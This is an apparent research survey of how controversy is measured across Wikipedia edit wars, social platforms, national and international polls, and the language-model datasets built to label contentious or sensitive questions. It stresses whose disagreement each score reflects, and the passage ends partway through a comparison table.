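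This outcome depends on how the multiplier, E, is defined. The 2014 study describes E as everyone who edited the article, but the 2012 paper on conflict dynamics describes it as the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts. Under the 2012 definition, the three regulars score 600 × 3 = 1,800 and the crowd still scores 24,500, so the order reverses. The 2014 study says it uses the same method as the earlier work, so one of the descriptions may be imprecise. Anyone who recomputes the score has to choose between them.

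Disputes among small groups of editors are common. Yasseri and colleagues found that, for many articles, the five most active pairs of editors accounted for nearly all of M over long stretches of the article's history. Their share fell below half only for heavily edited articles that were already controversial, where new editors kept replacing those who had left. The articles at the top of the English list therefore probably reflect disagreement among more editors than a typical disputed article does.

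A dispute among a few editors can have more effect on the rankings in a smaller Wikipedia edition. When Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész collected their figures, 1,255 users had edited Romanian Wikipedia in the previous month, compared with 151,549 for English. The ten most controversial Romanian articles include the one on Lugoj, a small city. A few residents with a grievance could plausibly have put it there, though the list doesn't identify the editors involved.

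*Global Patterns of Knowledge* (Matsui, Toriumi and colleagues, 2025) examined edits from 2001 to 2024 in more than 150 editions and confirmed that editing remains concentrated. A small group of editors dominated each of the four genres studied: science, cooking, conspiracy theories and controversies. Other editors reverted the most active contributors less often in science and cooking, but more often in conspiracy theories and controversies. That pattern supports M's assumption that reverts between experienced editors are a sign of real conflict. But the study mainly examined which articles each language community specializes in, and it did not produce new rankings of conflict.

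### Different accounts without a fight

Two multilingual studies from 2026 compare the content of the editions rather than the behavior of their editors. They measure differences between populations, and an edition can differ from all the others without any conflict among its own editors.

In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) studied how 20 editions describe the two sides in 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English and used a dictionary of verbs to score how much power, agency and approval each sentence gives to the people in it. "Defeated", for example, implies that its subject has power, while "survived" suggests vulnerability. When an edition's own language community had fought in a war, its articles portrayed that community's side differently from the enemy. Some editions made their own side look more powerful, and others made it look less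 powerful. Editions whose communities had not been involved gave much more similar accounts.

Xia and Gomez-Zara use the rate of reverts only as a possible explanation for these differences, not as the outcome. They also left out wars in which the opposing sides shared an official language, because they could not assign an edition to one side. This makes the study less likely to capture conflict within an edition, since the two sides in those wars would be the most likely to edit the same page and disagree over it.

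Chen compared the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts, also in 20 editions. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists indicated how differently two editions described a concept. Because such models match some pairs of languages better than others, Chen subtracted the average distance for 30 neutral concepts, such as chemical elements and colors, in the same pair of languages. Religious concepts differed most and scientific ones least with all three models Chen tried, but the difference for religion was clearly above the neutral baseline with only one. Chen acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish real disagreement from a difference in emphasis.

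The article on evolution was one of seven that editors had fought over in all three of Yasseri's language groups, yet in Chen's comparison evolution was among the concepts that the editions described most alike. The comparison between the two studies is loose, because the edit-war data end in March 2010, Chen's study dates from 2026, and they cover different sets of languages. Still, the findings are compatible, since editors in several languages can fight over the same topic and end up with similar articles. A developer who looked only for differences between editions would overlook such a dispute.

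### Contention on Twitter

On Twitter, how measured contention changes over time depends on whether everybody is counted or only those who take a side. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues measured daily contention over "The Dress", Brexit and the 2016 US presidential election. They used a 10% sample of tweets and assigned a stance only when a tweet contained an explicit hashtag, such as #imwithher for Clinton or #maga for Trump.

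Among tweets with a stance, contention was high throughout. When the calculation included all the tweets in each day's sample and treated the rest as having no stance, contention stood out only around notable events. In the election data, it had small peaks on the days of the presidential debates and after the release of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording of Trump that caused a scandal, and a much larger one on election day.

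The peaks could appear without any change in how divided people were, because the score rises with the square of the share who take a side, as it did with voter turnout. If that share rises from 1% of tweets on an ordinary day to 3% on election day, with an even split both times, the score is nine times as high. This increase would help a platform decide when to bring in extra moderators. But an assistant that used the same score to decide whether a question has two sides might, on an ordinary day, treat the election as settled.

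The numbers are based on tweets rather than people, so a campaigner who posted fifty times in a day counted fifty times. Tweets that took a side without using one of the chosen hashtags counted as having no stance, which lowers the score for all tweets. People who read the arguments but posted nothing were not in the data.

### Who votes, comments and posts

Most platform scores leave out silent readers. *Anger Breeds Controversy* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) explains, for example, that Reddit automatically labels a comment controversial when it has many upvotes and a similar number of downvotes. The label therefore depends entirely on the people who vote.

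Because many readers don't comment, contention among commenters can be higher or lower than contention among all readers. Suppose 10,000 people read a post, 500 are for it, 500 are against it and the rest don't care. If only the 500 supporters and 500 opponents comment, contention is 1.00 among commenters and 0.01 among readers. Now suppose the readers are evenly split, but one in ten supporters comments and only one in a hundred opponents does. Contention is then 1.00 among readers but 0.33 among commenters.

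Recent studies show how unevenly people take part:

- On Facebook, *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) examined 294,988 people who had commented on posts in a French study of fake news. Only 7.1% had ever voiced a challenge, and more than four in five of those had done so just once.
- In news comments, *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that most commenters had posted only one or two comments. The data exclude people who never comment, so participation is even more unequal among readers as a whole.
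- On X, formerly Twitter, users can attach explanatory "Community Notes" to posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) counted 1.6 million notes by 227,702 contributors over four years. One account, apparently automated, had written 33,186 of them, about one in fifty. A small group also supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings.
- The same program has far more raters than writers. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), about 40,000 people write a note in a given month, while 605,000 write or rate one.

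A score based on written notes would therefore describe a much smaller group than one based on ratings, even on the same platform and in the same month.

A platform's users can be unrepresentative even when no small group dominates the discussion. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 people who had posted on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about OpenAI's chatbot. The median was one post each, only 32 people had more than 50, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters. But everyone in the data had chosen to discuss ChatGPT on Reddit, and the number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers. A developer who scored controversies from these posts would learn what divides people who discuss ChatGPT in public, and those people may differ from people who only use it.

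## What counts as controversial in national and international surveys?

Pollsters can reach people who never post, edit or vote on a comment. They can also ask two populations the same question to see whether an item that is settled in one is contested in the other.

### Scientists and the public

Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) compares two American populations on 13 questions about science and technology. Pew, a polling organization, interviewed 2,002 adults by telephone in 2014 and conducted an online survey of 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society.

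Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated contention for both groups. The scores were similar for offshore drilling and fracking, but far apart for evolution, climate change and research on animals. Applying their formula to the published percentages, with missing answers counted as no stance, gives these figures for seven of the questions:

| Question | US adults | AAAS members |
|---|---|---|
| Have living things evolved? | 0.81 | 0.08 |
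| Cause of climate change (three answers) | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Use of animals in research | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| More offshore drilling | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| More fracking | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Safety of food grown with pesticides | 0.77 | 0.84 |

On evolution, 98% of the scientists said that humans and other living things have evolved over time, while 31% of the adults said that living things have always existed in their present form. The scientists' score of 0.08 is an upper limit, calculated as if the other 2% all rejected evolution.

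Two groups can be about equally divided, and so have similar scores, even when their majorities are on opposite sides. On pesticides, 69% of the adults said the food was generally unsafe, while 68% of the scientists said it was generally safe. An assistant that received only the two scores couldn't detect this disagreement.

Pew Research Center also asked the adults what they thought scientists believed. Of these adults, 29% said that scientists do not agree that humans evolved, and 37% said that scientists do not agree that human activity is warming the earth, although 87% of the AAAS members said that it is. These answers reflect perceived controversy, and they suggest that raters can misjudge what divides a group they don't belong to, even when the question names the group, as Pew's did.

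AAAS members are not a perfect sampling frame for scientists either. *Scientists and public disagree, but let's not get too excited* (The Conversation, 2015) notes that 35% of the respondents were 65 or older, and that people who join a society for advancing science may be more outward-facing than many of their colleagues. The mix of disciplines also affects the results on some questions. Among engineers, 53% supported fracking, compared with only 25% of members in biology and medicine, so engineers alone would score close to 1.00. Pew Research Center found a similar gap on offshore drilling, which 56% of engineers favored, compared with 32% of all members. Discipline made little difference on climate change, which 89% of the earth scientists and 87% of all members attributed mostly to human activity.

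### One country, fifty states

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues also obtained the 2014 answers to 52 questions on iSideWith, the voting-advice website, for the whole country and for each state. Nationally, the least contentious question was whether the federal government should keep protecting national parks, which scored 0.26, followed by background checks for all gun buyers, at 0.39. If all visitors answered, those scores correspond to majorities of about 93% and 89%. Several questions, including whether the United States should formally declare war on ISIS, scored above 0.99, which requires a split no wider than 55 to 45.

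"Do you support increased gun control?" was among the most contentious questions nationally, and a map shows that contention over it varies by state. A national score near 1 can also come from pooling states that lean heavily in opposite directions. An assistant relying on that score would then misjudge opinion where most of its users live, even though all of them are American.

The two gun questions also show that how controversial a topic appears depends on the exact question asked. Gun control is among the most contested topics in the United States, but nearly nine in ten visitors agreed about background checks. The website's visitors were self-selected, but that probably doesn't fully explain a majority this large. A developer who marked the whole topic "contested" would have an assistant present background checks as if opinion were evenly divided.

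### Same-sex marriage since 1996

Contention also changes with time. The polling company Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognize same-sex marriages as valid. Four of its polls show the rise, the fall and a recent turn:

| Poll | Should be valid | Should not | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% | 68% | 0.73 |
| November 2012 | 53% | 46% | 0.98 |
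| May 2023 | 71% | 28% | 0.80 |
| May 2026 | 65% | 32% | 0.83 |

When Dori-Hacohen and colleagues analyzed the series in 2017, contention had recently peaked and was falling as support grew. Support has since slipped from its high of 71%, and contention has started to rise again. The rise is small, and the 2026 poll has a margin of error of four points, so its contention score could be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.88. But support has fallen in each of the last three annual polls, which is more convincing than any single change.

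The 2026 figures fit Rystrøm's suggestion that the question is less contentious among Democrats than among Republicans. Contention is 0.42 among Democrats, 0.80 among independents and 0.89 among Republicans. Support for recognition is 87% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans.

Republicans were even more divided in 2021 and 2022, when 55% of them supported recognition, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). They have since become less divided as more of them oppose it, while the country as a whole has become slightly more divided. Gallup warned in 2025 that steady national support was hiding a widening gap between the parties, but a single national score can't show that gap.

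### Six questions in six countries

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 people in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviors was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue. Pew's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) describes the results, and Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives the full percentages.

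To calculate a contention score from three answers, we have to decide which of them conflict. In the table below, we count "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" as one stance, because people who give either answer aren't condemning the behavior. We count people who said that it depends, or who gave no answer, as having no stance.

| Behavior | United States | Brazil | Germany | Nigeria | Indonesia | South Korea |
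|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Abortion | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Extramarital affairs | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Contraceptives | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Divorce | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gambling | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

Of the behaviors in the table, abortion and homosexuality are the two most contentious in the United States but the two least contentious in Indonesia. Indonesians are most divided over divorce, which 45% call unacceptable and 46% do not. Most Americans agree about affairs, which 90% condemn, but Germans are split, with 55% condemning them and 43% not. Gambling comes closest to being contested in every country, although 89% of Indonesians object to it.

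Homosexuality has almost the same low controversy score in Germany and Nigeria, although the majorities hold opposite views. In Nigeria, 96% of respondents call it unacceptable, while in Germany 94% call it acceptable or not a moral issue. An assistant that treated the question as settled in both countries would still need to know which view most people hold in each.

The decision to merge two answers matters most in Germany. If all three answers counted as conflicting stances, Germany's score for homosexuality would rise from 0.19 to 0.78, because 56% of Germans chose "acceptable" and 38% chose "not a moral issue". Those two groups would hardly disagree with each other. Nigeria's score would stay low, at 0.12, so applying the formula without merging the answers would make Germany look much more divided than Nigeria.

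Religion can't replace country as the reference population, because people of the same religion hold different views in different countries. Pew Research Center found that 93% of Indonesian Muslims consider abortion wrong, compared with a third of Israeli Muslims. Among European Christians, the figure ranges from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain. Religion also matters within a country. Contention over alcohol is 0.84 among Nigerian Christians, who are fairly evenly split, and 0.56 among Nigerian Muslims, 82% of whom object to drinking.

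These scores can go out of date, too. The share of Kenyans who consider divorce wrong fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. Both countries were close to evenly divided in 2013 and had become less so by 2025.

### Within countries and between them

With answers from all 25 countries, the pooling rule can separate disagreement within countries from disagreement between them. This calculation gives each country equal weight and leaves out people with no stance. For homosexuality, pooled contention is 0.93, of which 0.61 comes from disagreement within countries and 0.32, about a third, from differences between them.

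For extramarital affairs, pooled contention is 0.71, and differences between countries account for only 0.04 of it. A majority in each of the 25 countries condemns affairs. A score based on differences between national averages would miss the split within France and Germany, where more than 40% of adults do not consider affairs wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues estimate a similar range for broader attitudes. Differences between countries account for as little as 12% of the variation (in economic left–right views) and as much as 42% (in commitment to democracy).

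Weighting countries equally affects the pooled score. If each country counted in proportion to its population, India would carry roughly two-fifths of the weight and Sweden well under 1%. Ten of the 25 countries surveyed are in Europe, and neither China nor any Arab country is included, so the pooled score doesn't represent the world.

### Checking Delphi against American opinion

Researchers can also use contention scores from surveys to test a model. In the 2023 audit of Delphi, Rystrøm tested whether the model was less certain about questions that divided Americans more. Delphi was an experimental system with 11 billion parameters that was never widely used, and its answers are weak evidence about current assistants. The design is still useful because it would work with any population's polls.

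Rystrøm took social issues from iSideWith and turned each question into a statement, such as "I support the death penalty." OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote three rewordings of each statement, since small changes in phrasing can alter a model's answer. For every version, Delphi gave probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral". Rystrøm used these to calculate *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when it is spread evenly over the three. If Delphi's uncertainty reflected public disagreement, entropy would be higher for more contentious statements.

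Across 84 statements and rewordings, there was no association (p = 0.37). Delphi was confident about most statements, however divided iSideWith's users were.

The statistical test is weak evidence for this. All four versions of a statement share one contention score, and Rystrøm's model includes a separate baseline for every topic. Those baselines can account for the contention scores completely, leaving no variation for entropy to explain. One would then expect the reported effect of exactly zero, with a standard error of zero. Rystrøm's plot of the raw data is more informative. It shows low entropy for most statements at every level of contention, and a wide range of contention even where entropy was high.

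A second test treated Delphi's output as a prediction of the share of people who would say yes. On average, the prediction was off by 39 percentage points for all iSideWith users, about 28 for Democrats and about 56 for Republicans. The coefficients in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table, but they point in the same direction. Rystrøm cautions that iSideWith's own bias makes it hard to tell how much of the skew comes from Delphi.

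Using another country's polls would change the contention scores but not Delphi's answers to the same English statements. If Delphi were nearly certain that homosexuality is acceptable, for example, its certainty would fit German opinion, where the contention score is 0.19, but badly misrepresent South Korean opinion, where it is 0.99. Researchers would also have to drop several statements, such as those on the First Amendment, the Confederate flag and Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care. Delphi would probably still be overconfident, since a model that is sure about nearly everything can't match any population that is divided on some questions and united on others.

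### Limits of survey scores

Pollsters can measure controversy only on the questions they ask. Pew did not ask Indians about pornography, so India has no score for it, which is different from a low score. Local disputes are even less likely to appear. Editors of Spanish Wikipedia fought bitterly over a Mexican football club, but a pollster designing a survey for 25 countries would be unlikely to ask about it.

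Wording can change a score without any change in opinion. In the 2014 survey of US adults, a question with three answers on the cause of climate change gives a contention of 0.89. Another question in the survey, on whether there is solid evidence of warming, gives 0.72. Neither figure is wrong, so "climate change" doesn't have a single score, even for one group of people in one month.

Smaller changes in phrasing may matter less. In May 2006, Gallup asked half its sample about marriages between "same-sex couples" and the other half about marriages between "homosexuals". Support was 42% with the first wording and 39% with the second, a difference that chance could explain. The order of questions may have had a larger effect. In May 2004, 42% supported recognizing these marriages when asked after other questions on gay rights, compared with 32% in July, when those questions were left out. Contention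 was 0.92 in the May poll and 0.79 in the July poll. But polls with and without the other questions gave almost the same result in 2005, so order may not fully explain the 2004 difference.

Translation adds to these problems in international surveys. Even in English, Pew Research Center used "morally wrong" in the United States and "morally unacceptable" elsewhere. People might use one term more readily than the other, and equivalents in Korean or Indonesian could be stronger or weaker than either.

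Answers such as "it depends" cause a larger problem that is easier to measure. In Israel, 31% did not object to abortion, 40% did, and 26% volunteered that it depends on the situation. Contention is 0.50 if that last group counts as having no stance and 0.91 if we leave it out of the population. Pew's results for the United States list no such answer, and contention there is 0.98. Much of the apparent difference between the two countries could therefore come from how Pew recorded the answers.

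Two analysts using the same poll could report opposite trends in contention if they treat missing opinions differently. Between 2023 and 2025, support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls fell from 71% to 68%, opposition rose from 28% to 29%, and the share with no opinion rose from 1% to 3%. Contention falls from 0.80 to 0.79 if people with no opinion are counted as having no stance, but rises from 0.81 to 0.84 if they are left out. These changes are too small to interpret as real shifts in opinion.

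People may also conceal a view that could get them into trouble. Same-sex relations are a crime in Nigeria, so a respondent who sees nothing wrong with them has good reason not to tell an interviewer. If the true share of Nigerians who don't object were 10% rather than 4%, contention would be 0.36 instead of 0.15. The survey can't show how many people held back. A low score is therefore less trustworthy in a country that punishes dissent than in one that doesn't.

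The survey method can also affect how divided a public appears. Pew surveyed Americans and Australians primarily online and used interviewers in many other countries. It advises caution when comparing results across methods, because the differences are negligible for some questions and pronounced for others. People may disclose more online than to an interviewer, which could make the American public look more divided than publics surveyed by interviewers.

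The reliability of an online survey depends partly on how its respondents are chosen. The AAAS members answered online, but Pew drew them at random from the society's US membership, so the results represent that membership with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The iSideWith results have no such margin because visitors to the website chose to take part.

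## Whose controversies are recorded in the datasets used to build and test language models?

Pollsters ask people for their own views, but researchers who build datasets for language models more often ask raters whether an item would divide other people, so their labels record perceived controversy. These labels can depend on the people whose activity supplied the items, the raters, and the public the raters have in mind when they answer. These three groups can be quite different, and researchers don't always describe all of them.

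### Wikipedia topics

Sznajder, Gera and colleagues at IBM Research scored 3,561 Wikipedia topics in *Controversy in Context* (2019). They started from articles under edit protection, which restricts who may change a page, because they expected many of these to be controversial. They left out names of people, organizations, places and artifacts, which removes much of what Wikipedia's editors fight over. This would have excluded George W. Bush, Muhammad and the Spanish edition's football clubs, along with many other disputes specific to one country or region.

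At least ten crowd workers saw each title with its Wikipedia description and were instructed to "mark if this is a topic that people are likely to argue about." The score is the share of raters who marked the topic, converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. No rater marked 1,182 of the topics, a third of the total.

Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025) reused the scores in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, which lists "Snow leopard" and "theater" as uncontroversial, "Feminism" and "Pornography" as controversial, and "Jehovah" and "1956 Winter Olympics" as in between. A score in the middle of the scale means that about half the raters expected an argument, not that everyone expected a mild one. A topic that causes small quarrels everywhere could score 10, while a bitter dispute that half the raters had never heard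 of could score 5.

Pairs of raters agreed with an average kappa of 0.53, which is respectable for such a loose question. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If each rater marked 30% of the topics, for instance, their answers would match 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.53 would mean that they matched about 80% of the time.

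The instruction refers to "people" without naming a country, and Sznajder and colleagues don't report where the raters lived or which languages they spoke. They do note that raters can have different contexts in mind. For example, some people see pollution as neutral, while others connect it with environmental debates. Raters might make that connection because they live in a country where such a debate is under way.

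To check a model trained on the Wikipedia scores, Seckin and colleagues labelled Reddit posts using nearly the same instruction. Two of them labelled 200 posts, discussed their disagreements and refined their definition of controversy. On new posts they reached a kappa of 0.82. They had chosen posts from across the whole range of predicted scores, which may have made agreement easier. The discussion probably also helped, by teaching the two researchers to apply one shared idea of what people argue about. Their high kappa is therefore weak evidence of how a wider public would label the same posts.

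*Controversy and Sentiment in Online News* (2014) describes an older dataset whose raters were all based in the United States. Twenty-five crowd workers rated 2,000 common nouns from news articles on a four-point scale, with seven ratings per word. Only "trusted" raters were used, meaning those who agreed substantially with known labels for a set of test words. Such screening catches people who click at random, but it can also exclude raters whose sense of controversy differs from that of whoever labelled the test words.

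### Quora questions and the "Western world"

*DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built at Apple from a 2017 release of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. It is unrelated to Delphi, the moral-judgment model that Rystrøm audited. The raters were in-house annotators, all native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe. Unlike Sznajder and colleagues, Sun and colleagues told the raters to think about the general public in the "Western world".

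Five raters scored each question on how likely it was to provoke a strong emotional reaction and how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions on it. Sun and colleagues labelled a question controversial if both average scores were at least 4. "Does God exist?" meets both conditions. "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" fails the first because people disagree about it without getting upset. "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" is upsetting, but it fails the second because people largely agree on the answer. The emotional rating adds something like conviction to the measure of contention, although the raters were estimating other people's feelings. Of the 29,201 questions, 2,281 (about 8%) met both conditions.

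The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement like kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.35 for both ratings. An average hides this disagreement. On a five-point scale, three ratings of 5 and two of 2 average 3.8, so a question that most raters considered as divisive as possible would miss the cut-off.

Part of the trouble may be that the level of disagreement varies within the "Western world". In Pew's survey, Americans were more divided than Germans over abortion but less divided over extramarital affairs. A rater who knew this would still have to decide how to combine the two countries. Someone who has spent most of their life in Britain or Ireland may just think of that country.

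Disputes from outside the West are unlikely to be labeled controversial. Suppose a Quora user asked whether Indian universities should reserve places by caste. A rater who followed the instruction to consider whether the Western public argues about this could fairly answer no. A rater who didn't know the subject could choose "I don't understand the question enough to decide", an answer that Sun and colleagues removed before averaging. They also acknowledge that the data may miss some controversies entirely because of who uses Quora.

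A language model influenced the selection as well. More than nine in ten Quora questions are uncontroversial, so Sun and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score 483,007 of them from 1 to 5. They then sampled about a third of the questions that scored 4 or 5, but only about 1% of the rest. This saved the raters a lot of work, since only 84 of the 2,281 controversial questions had lower scores.

But there are far more questions with low scores than with high ones. If the share that raters judged controversial at each score held across the full collection, roughly 12,400 questions would be controversial, and GPT-3.5 scored about 5,900 of them, nearly half, at 3 or below. Sun and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it is imprecise because it extrapolates from those 84 questions. Still, it suggests that DELPHI mostly contains controversies that both GPT-3.5 and Apple's raters recognized,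 and misses many that only the raters would have noticed.

Contention changes over time, as it did for same-sex marriage in the United States, so Sun and colleagues suggest giving each label an expiration date.

### Korean news headlines

*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset built around a single country, South Korea. The team, which included researchers from the internet company Naver, collected 18,566 Korean titles. Of these, 10,433 were headlines of widely read news stories and 7,840 came from a daily list of the top ten social issues. Another 239 were citizens' petitions to the Blue House, then the president's office, that had received an official response. Members of the public chose the subjects of the petitions, which make up only about 1% of the titles, while newspapers and their readers determined most of the rest.

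HyperCLOVA, Naver's Korean language model, then generated several questions for each title. Three crowd workers labelled each question as sensitive or not and picked a reason if it was sensitive. Each question received the majority label. Of the 258 workers, 257 came from South Korea and one from China. About 88% had a college degree and only two were 65 or older, so they were not a cross-section of the country. Agreement between workers, measured by alpha, was 0.45. This is somewhat higher than for DELPHI, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

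"Sensitive" is a broader label than "controversial". Lee and colleagues distinguish three main types of sensitive question:

- A contentious question asks for an opinion on a divisive issue, such as whether school meals should be free.
- An ethical question has an answer that follows from a clear norm, such as whether to offer your seat to an elderly person on public transport.
- A predictive question asks about the future, such as whether to invest in Samsung.

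Only the contentious type resembles controversy, and it makes up 46.6% (about 23,000) of the 49,313 sensitive questions. Ethical questions are nearly the opposite, because they are ones on which people mostly agree. If a developer treated every sensitive question as controversial, an assistant would present several views on questions such as whether to give up a seat to an elderly person.

The labelling form's option for ethical questions refers to moral judgments generally accepted in Korean society. The option for contentious questions, which covers those that rank beliefs or stir up conflict between social groups, mentions no country. The omission probably made little difference because the raters and the headlines were Korean. Even so, all three raters agreed on only 44% of the questions labelled contentious.

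At least one of the labels matches polling. Lee and colleagues label the question "What do you think of homosexuals?" as contentious, and Pew found South Koreans almost evenly split over homosexuality. The same label would be wrong for Germany or Nigeria. Lee and colleagues warn that some of the issues may be specific to Korea and encourage other researchers to build datasets for their own societies.

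### Two responses to a national dataset

In *Bias Ahead*, Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) wanted prompts that would reveal unfair behavior in language models, but decided not to reuse the questions in SQuARe. They objected first that the questions come from South Korea, which limits how well they generalize. They also found the themes narrow and some labels inconsistent with their own definition of sensitivity.

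Their replacement, SENSY, has 12,801 prompts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare language models, wrote 9,365 of them, and ChatGPT generated the other 3,436. Two trained annotators labelled 2,710 prompts as sensitive.

SENSY still depends on a reference population with these sources, which replace Korean news readers with Chatbot Arena's visitors and ChatGPT's output on sensitive themes. The visitors chose their own subjects, but they also chose to come to the website, as iSideWith's respondents do. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit, offers one way to examine this sampling frame by comparing the languages of conversations in another Arena collection with those of the world's internet users. Language is only a rough guide to population, though, because a prompt in English could come from Texas, Lagos or Copenhagen.

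Voria and colleagues define "sensitive" as anything that could elicit strong emotions, cause discomfort or risk judgment. This definition doesn't specify a population either, so the two annotators had to decide for themselves whose emotions and judgment counted. They labelled the prompts independently and then settled their differences by discussion. The final labels therefore don't show which prompts they had initially disagreed on.

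Voria and colleagues write that this review took four two-hour sessions. If the annotators read all 12,801 prompts in that time, they had a little over two seconds for each and must have relied on first impressions. The sessions may have covered only part of the work.

Many of the sensitive prompts have little to do with controversy, such as "Why did my parent not invite me to their wedding?" and a request for help with downloading the latest movies for free. The first is painful and the second possibly illegal, so both may need careful answers, but neither requires an explanation of two opposing views. Voria and colleagues based SENSY's seven themes, which include religion, politics and health, on the work behind SQuARe, the dataset that SENSY replaces.

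Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FINEST*, took the opposite approach and kept the focus on Korea. They wanted to test and improve how language models answer sensitive questions in Korean, and assembled 19,439 of them from three sources:

- SQuARe supplied 11,186 questions, or 58%.
- A Korean dataset of offensive language supplied 6,021. Oh and colleagues used only entries already labelled "not offensive" and turned the claims in them into questions.
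- An English dataset of arguments supplied 2,232, or 11%, which they translated and also turned into questions.

The questions were selected to be relevant to Korean society, clear, accessible to a general audience and not tied to a particular moment. The English source was included to add broader issues, because the two Korean sources covered more specific topics.

Filtering translated questions can remove foreign disputes that mean little in South Korea, but it can't add Korean disputes that the English source lacked. In this case, the two Korean sources make up for that. A developer who started from an English list alone would end up with only the English-speaking world's disputes that also make sense in Korea.

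A question can also be relevant to Korean society without dividing it. South Koreans mostly agree about contraceptives, for example, but a question about them could easily count as relevant. Leaving out questions tied to a particular moment suits a test that researchers want to use for years, but it also removes new disputes, which may be the ones that a platform most needs to recognize. The collection is therefore a poor guide to what South Koreans are arguing about now.

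One of the questions is "Is the perception of homosexuality negative in Korea?" It specifies its own reference population, and a pollster could answer it with a percentage. Another is whether people with terminal illnesses should have a right to euthanasia, which is a matter of opinion. Both belong to the same set of sensitive questions, although an assistant should give the poll result for the first and might reasonably present several views on the second.

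### Common questions and local ones

A dataset can also combine a common set of questions for everyone with local sets on matters specific to one culture. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, a doctoral thesis (Banerjee, 2025), uses this design to test whether language models give culturally harmful answers. The common set has 863 questions for each of 11 cultures, or 9,493 in all, although one figure in the thesis shows 12 cultures.

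The common questions allow comparisons between cultures because every culture is asked about the same subjects. With only local questions, a developer couldn't tell whether one culture was more divided than another or had simply received more divisive questions. The local questions can cover disputes that hardly exist elsewhere, such as the edit wars over Mexican football clubs, which a developer would miss by using only the common questions.

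Banerjee defines the cultures by language, which can pool several countries. A single Spanish-speaking culture would combine Mexico, Spain and Argentina, as the Spanish edition of Wikipedia does. A language model generated all the questions, so the local sets contain what the model associates with each culture. Those questions may overlap with what people in the culture dispute, but only those people could confirm it.

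### Topics chosen without raters

Researchers who need only a few controversial topics often choose them without asking raters. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) took its topics from earlier studies and from ProCon, a website that presents arguments for and against debated proposals. The experiment measured how far 483 participants' attitudes changed when they read search results and listened to AI-generated podcasts on a topic.

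The three "highly controversial" topics were whether the United States should admit more refugees, whether people should be able to carry guns without a permit, and whether abortion should be legal. The three "moderately controversial" ones were whether cell phone radiation is safe, whether social networking sites are good for society, and whether obesity is a disease.

Wang and colleagues describe a highly controversial topic as one on which people tend to have strong attitudes. This describes strength of feeling more than disagreement, since people can feel strongly about something and all agree. Participants changed their attitudes more on the moderately controversial topics, which fits the idea that weaker attitudes are easier to change.

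The two groups of topics also differ in how closely they are tied to one country. Refugee admissions to the United States and permitless carry are mainly American disputes, while none of the moderately controversial topics belongs to a particular country. A Danish participant might have strong views on cell phone radiation and none on permitless carry, so the two labels would be reversed for that person. Wang and colleagues also recorded attributes that predict attitude strength, including how important the topic was to each participant. Those answers could show whether the labels fit the participants.

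For *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026), Cisneros-Velarde defined 30 topics, starting from a list of historical, political and religious topics that GPT-5 had proposed. No group of people voted on the list or labelled it. Any reference population comes from GPT-5's training text and the researcher's judgment, and neither is easy to describe. This matters less than it would for a content filter, because the experiment tests whether one-sided arguments can change a model's answers. The experiment needs questions with two arguable sides, but no estimate of how many people are on each.

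The reference population is clearer for the political-bias tests from OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies say their tests focus on the United States. A Danish developer using these tests at least knows where the disputes come from, but would have to guess with a list from GPT-5 or with crowd workers whose countries weren't reported.

### The datasets side by side

None of the scores in these datasets comes from people's own positions on the items, so none measures disagreement as a poll does. In the table, "inclusion" means that an item has no score of its own and counts as controversial or sensitive because the researchers kept it in the set.

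| Source | Items | Population behind the labels or the selection | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Controversy and Sentiment in Online News* | 2,000 common news nouns | 25 crowd workers in the United States | Rating of controversy on four levels |
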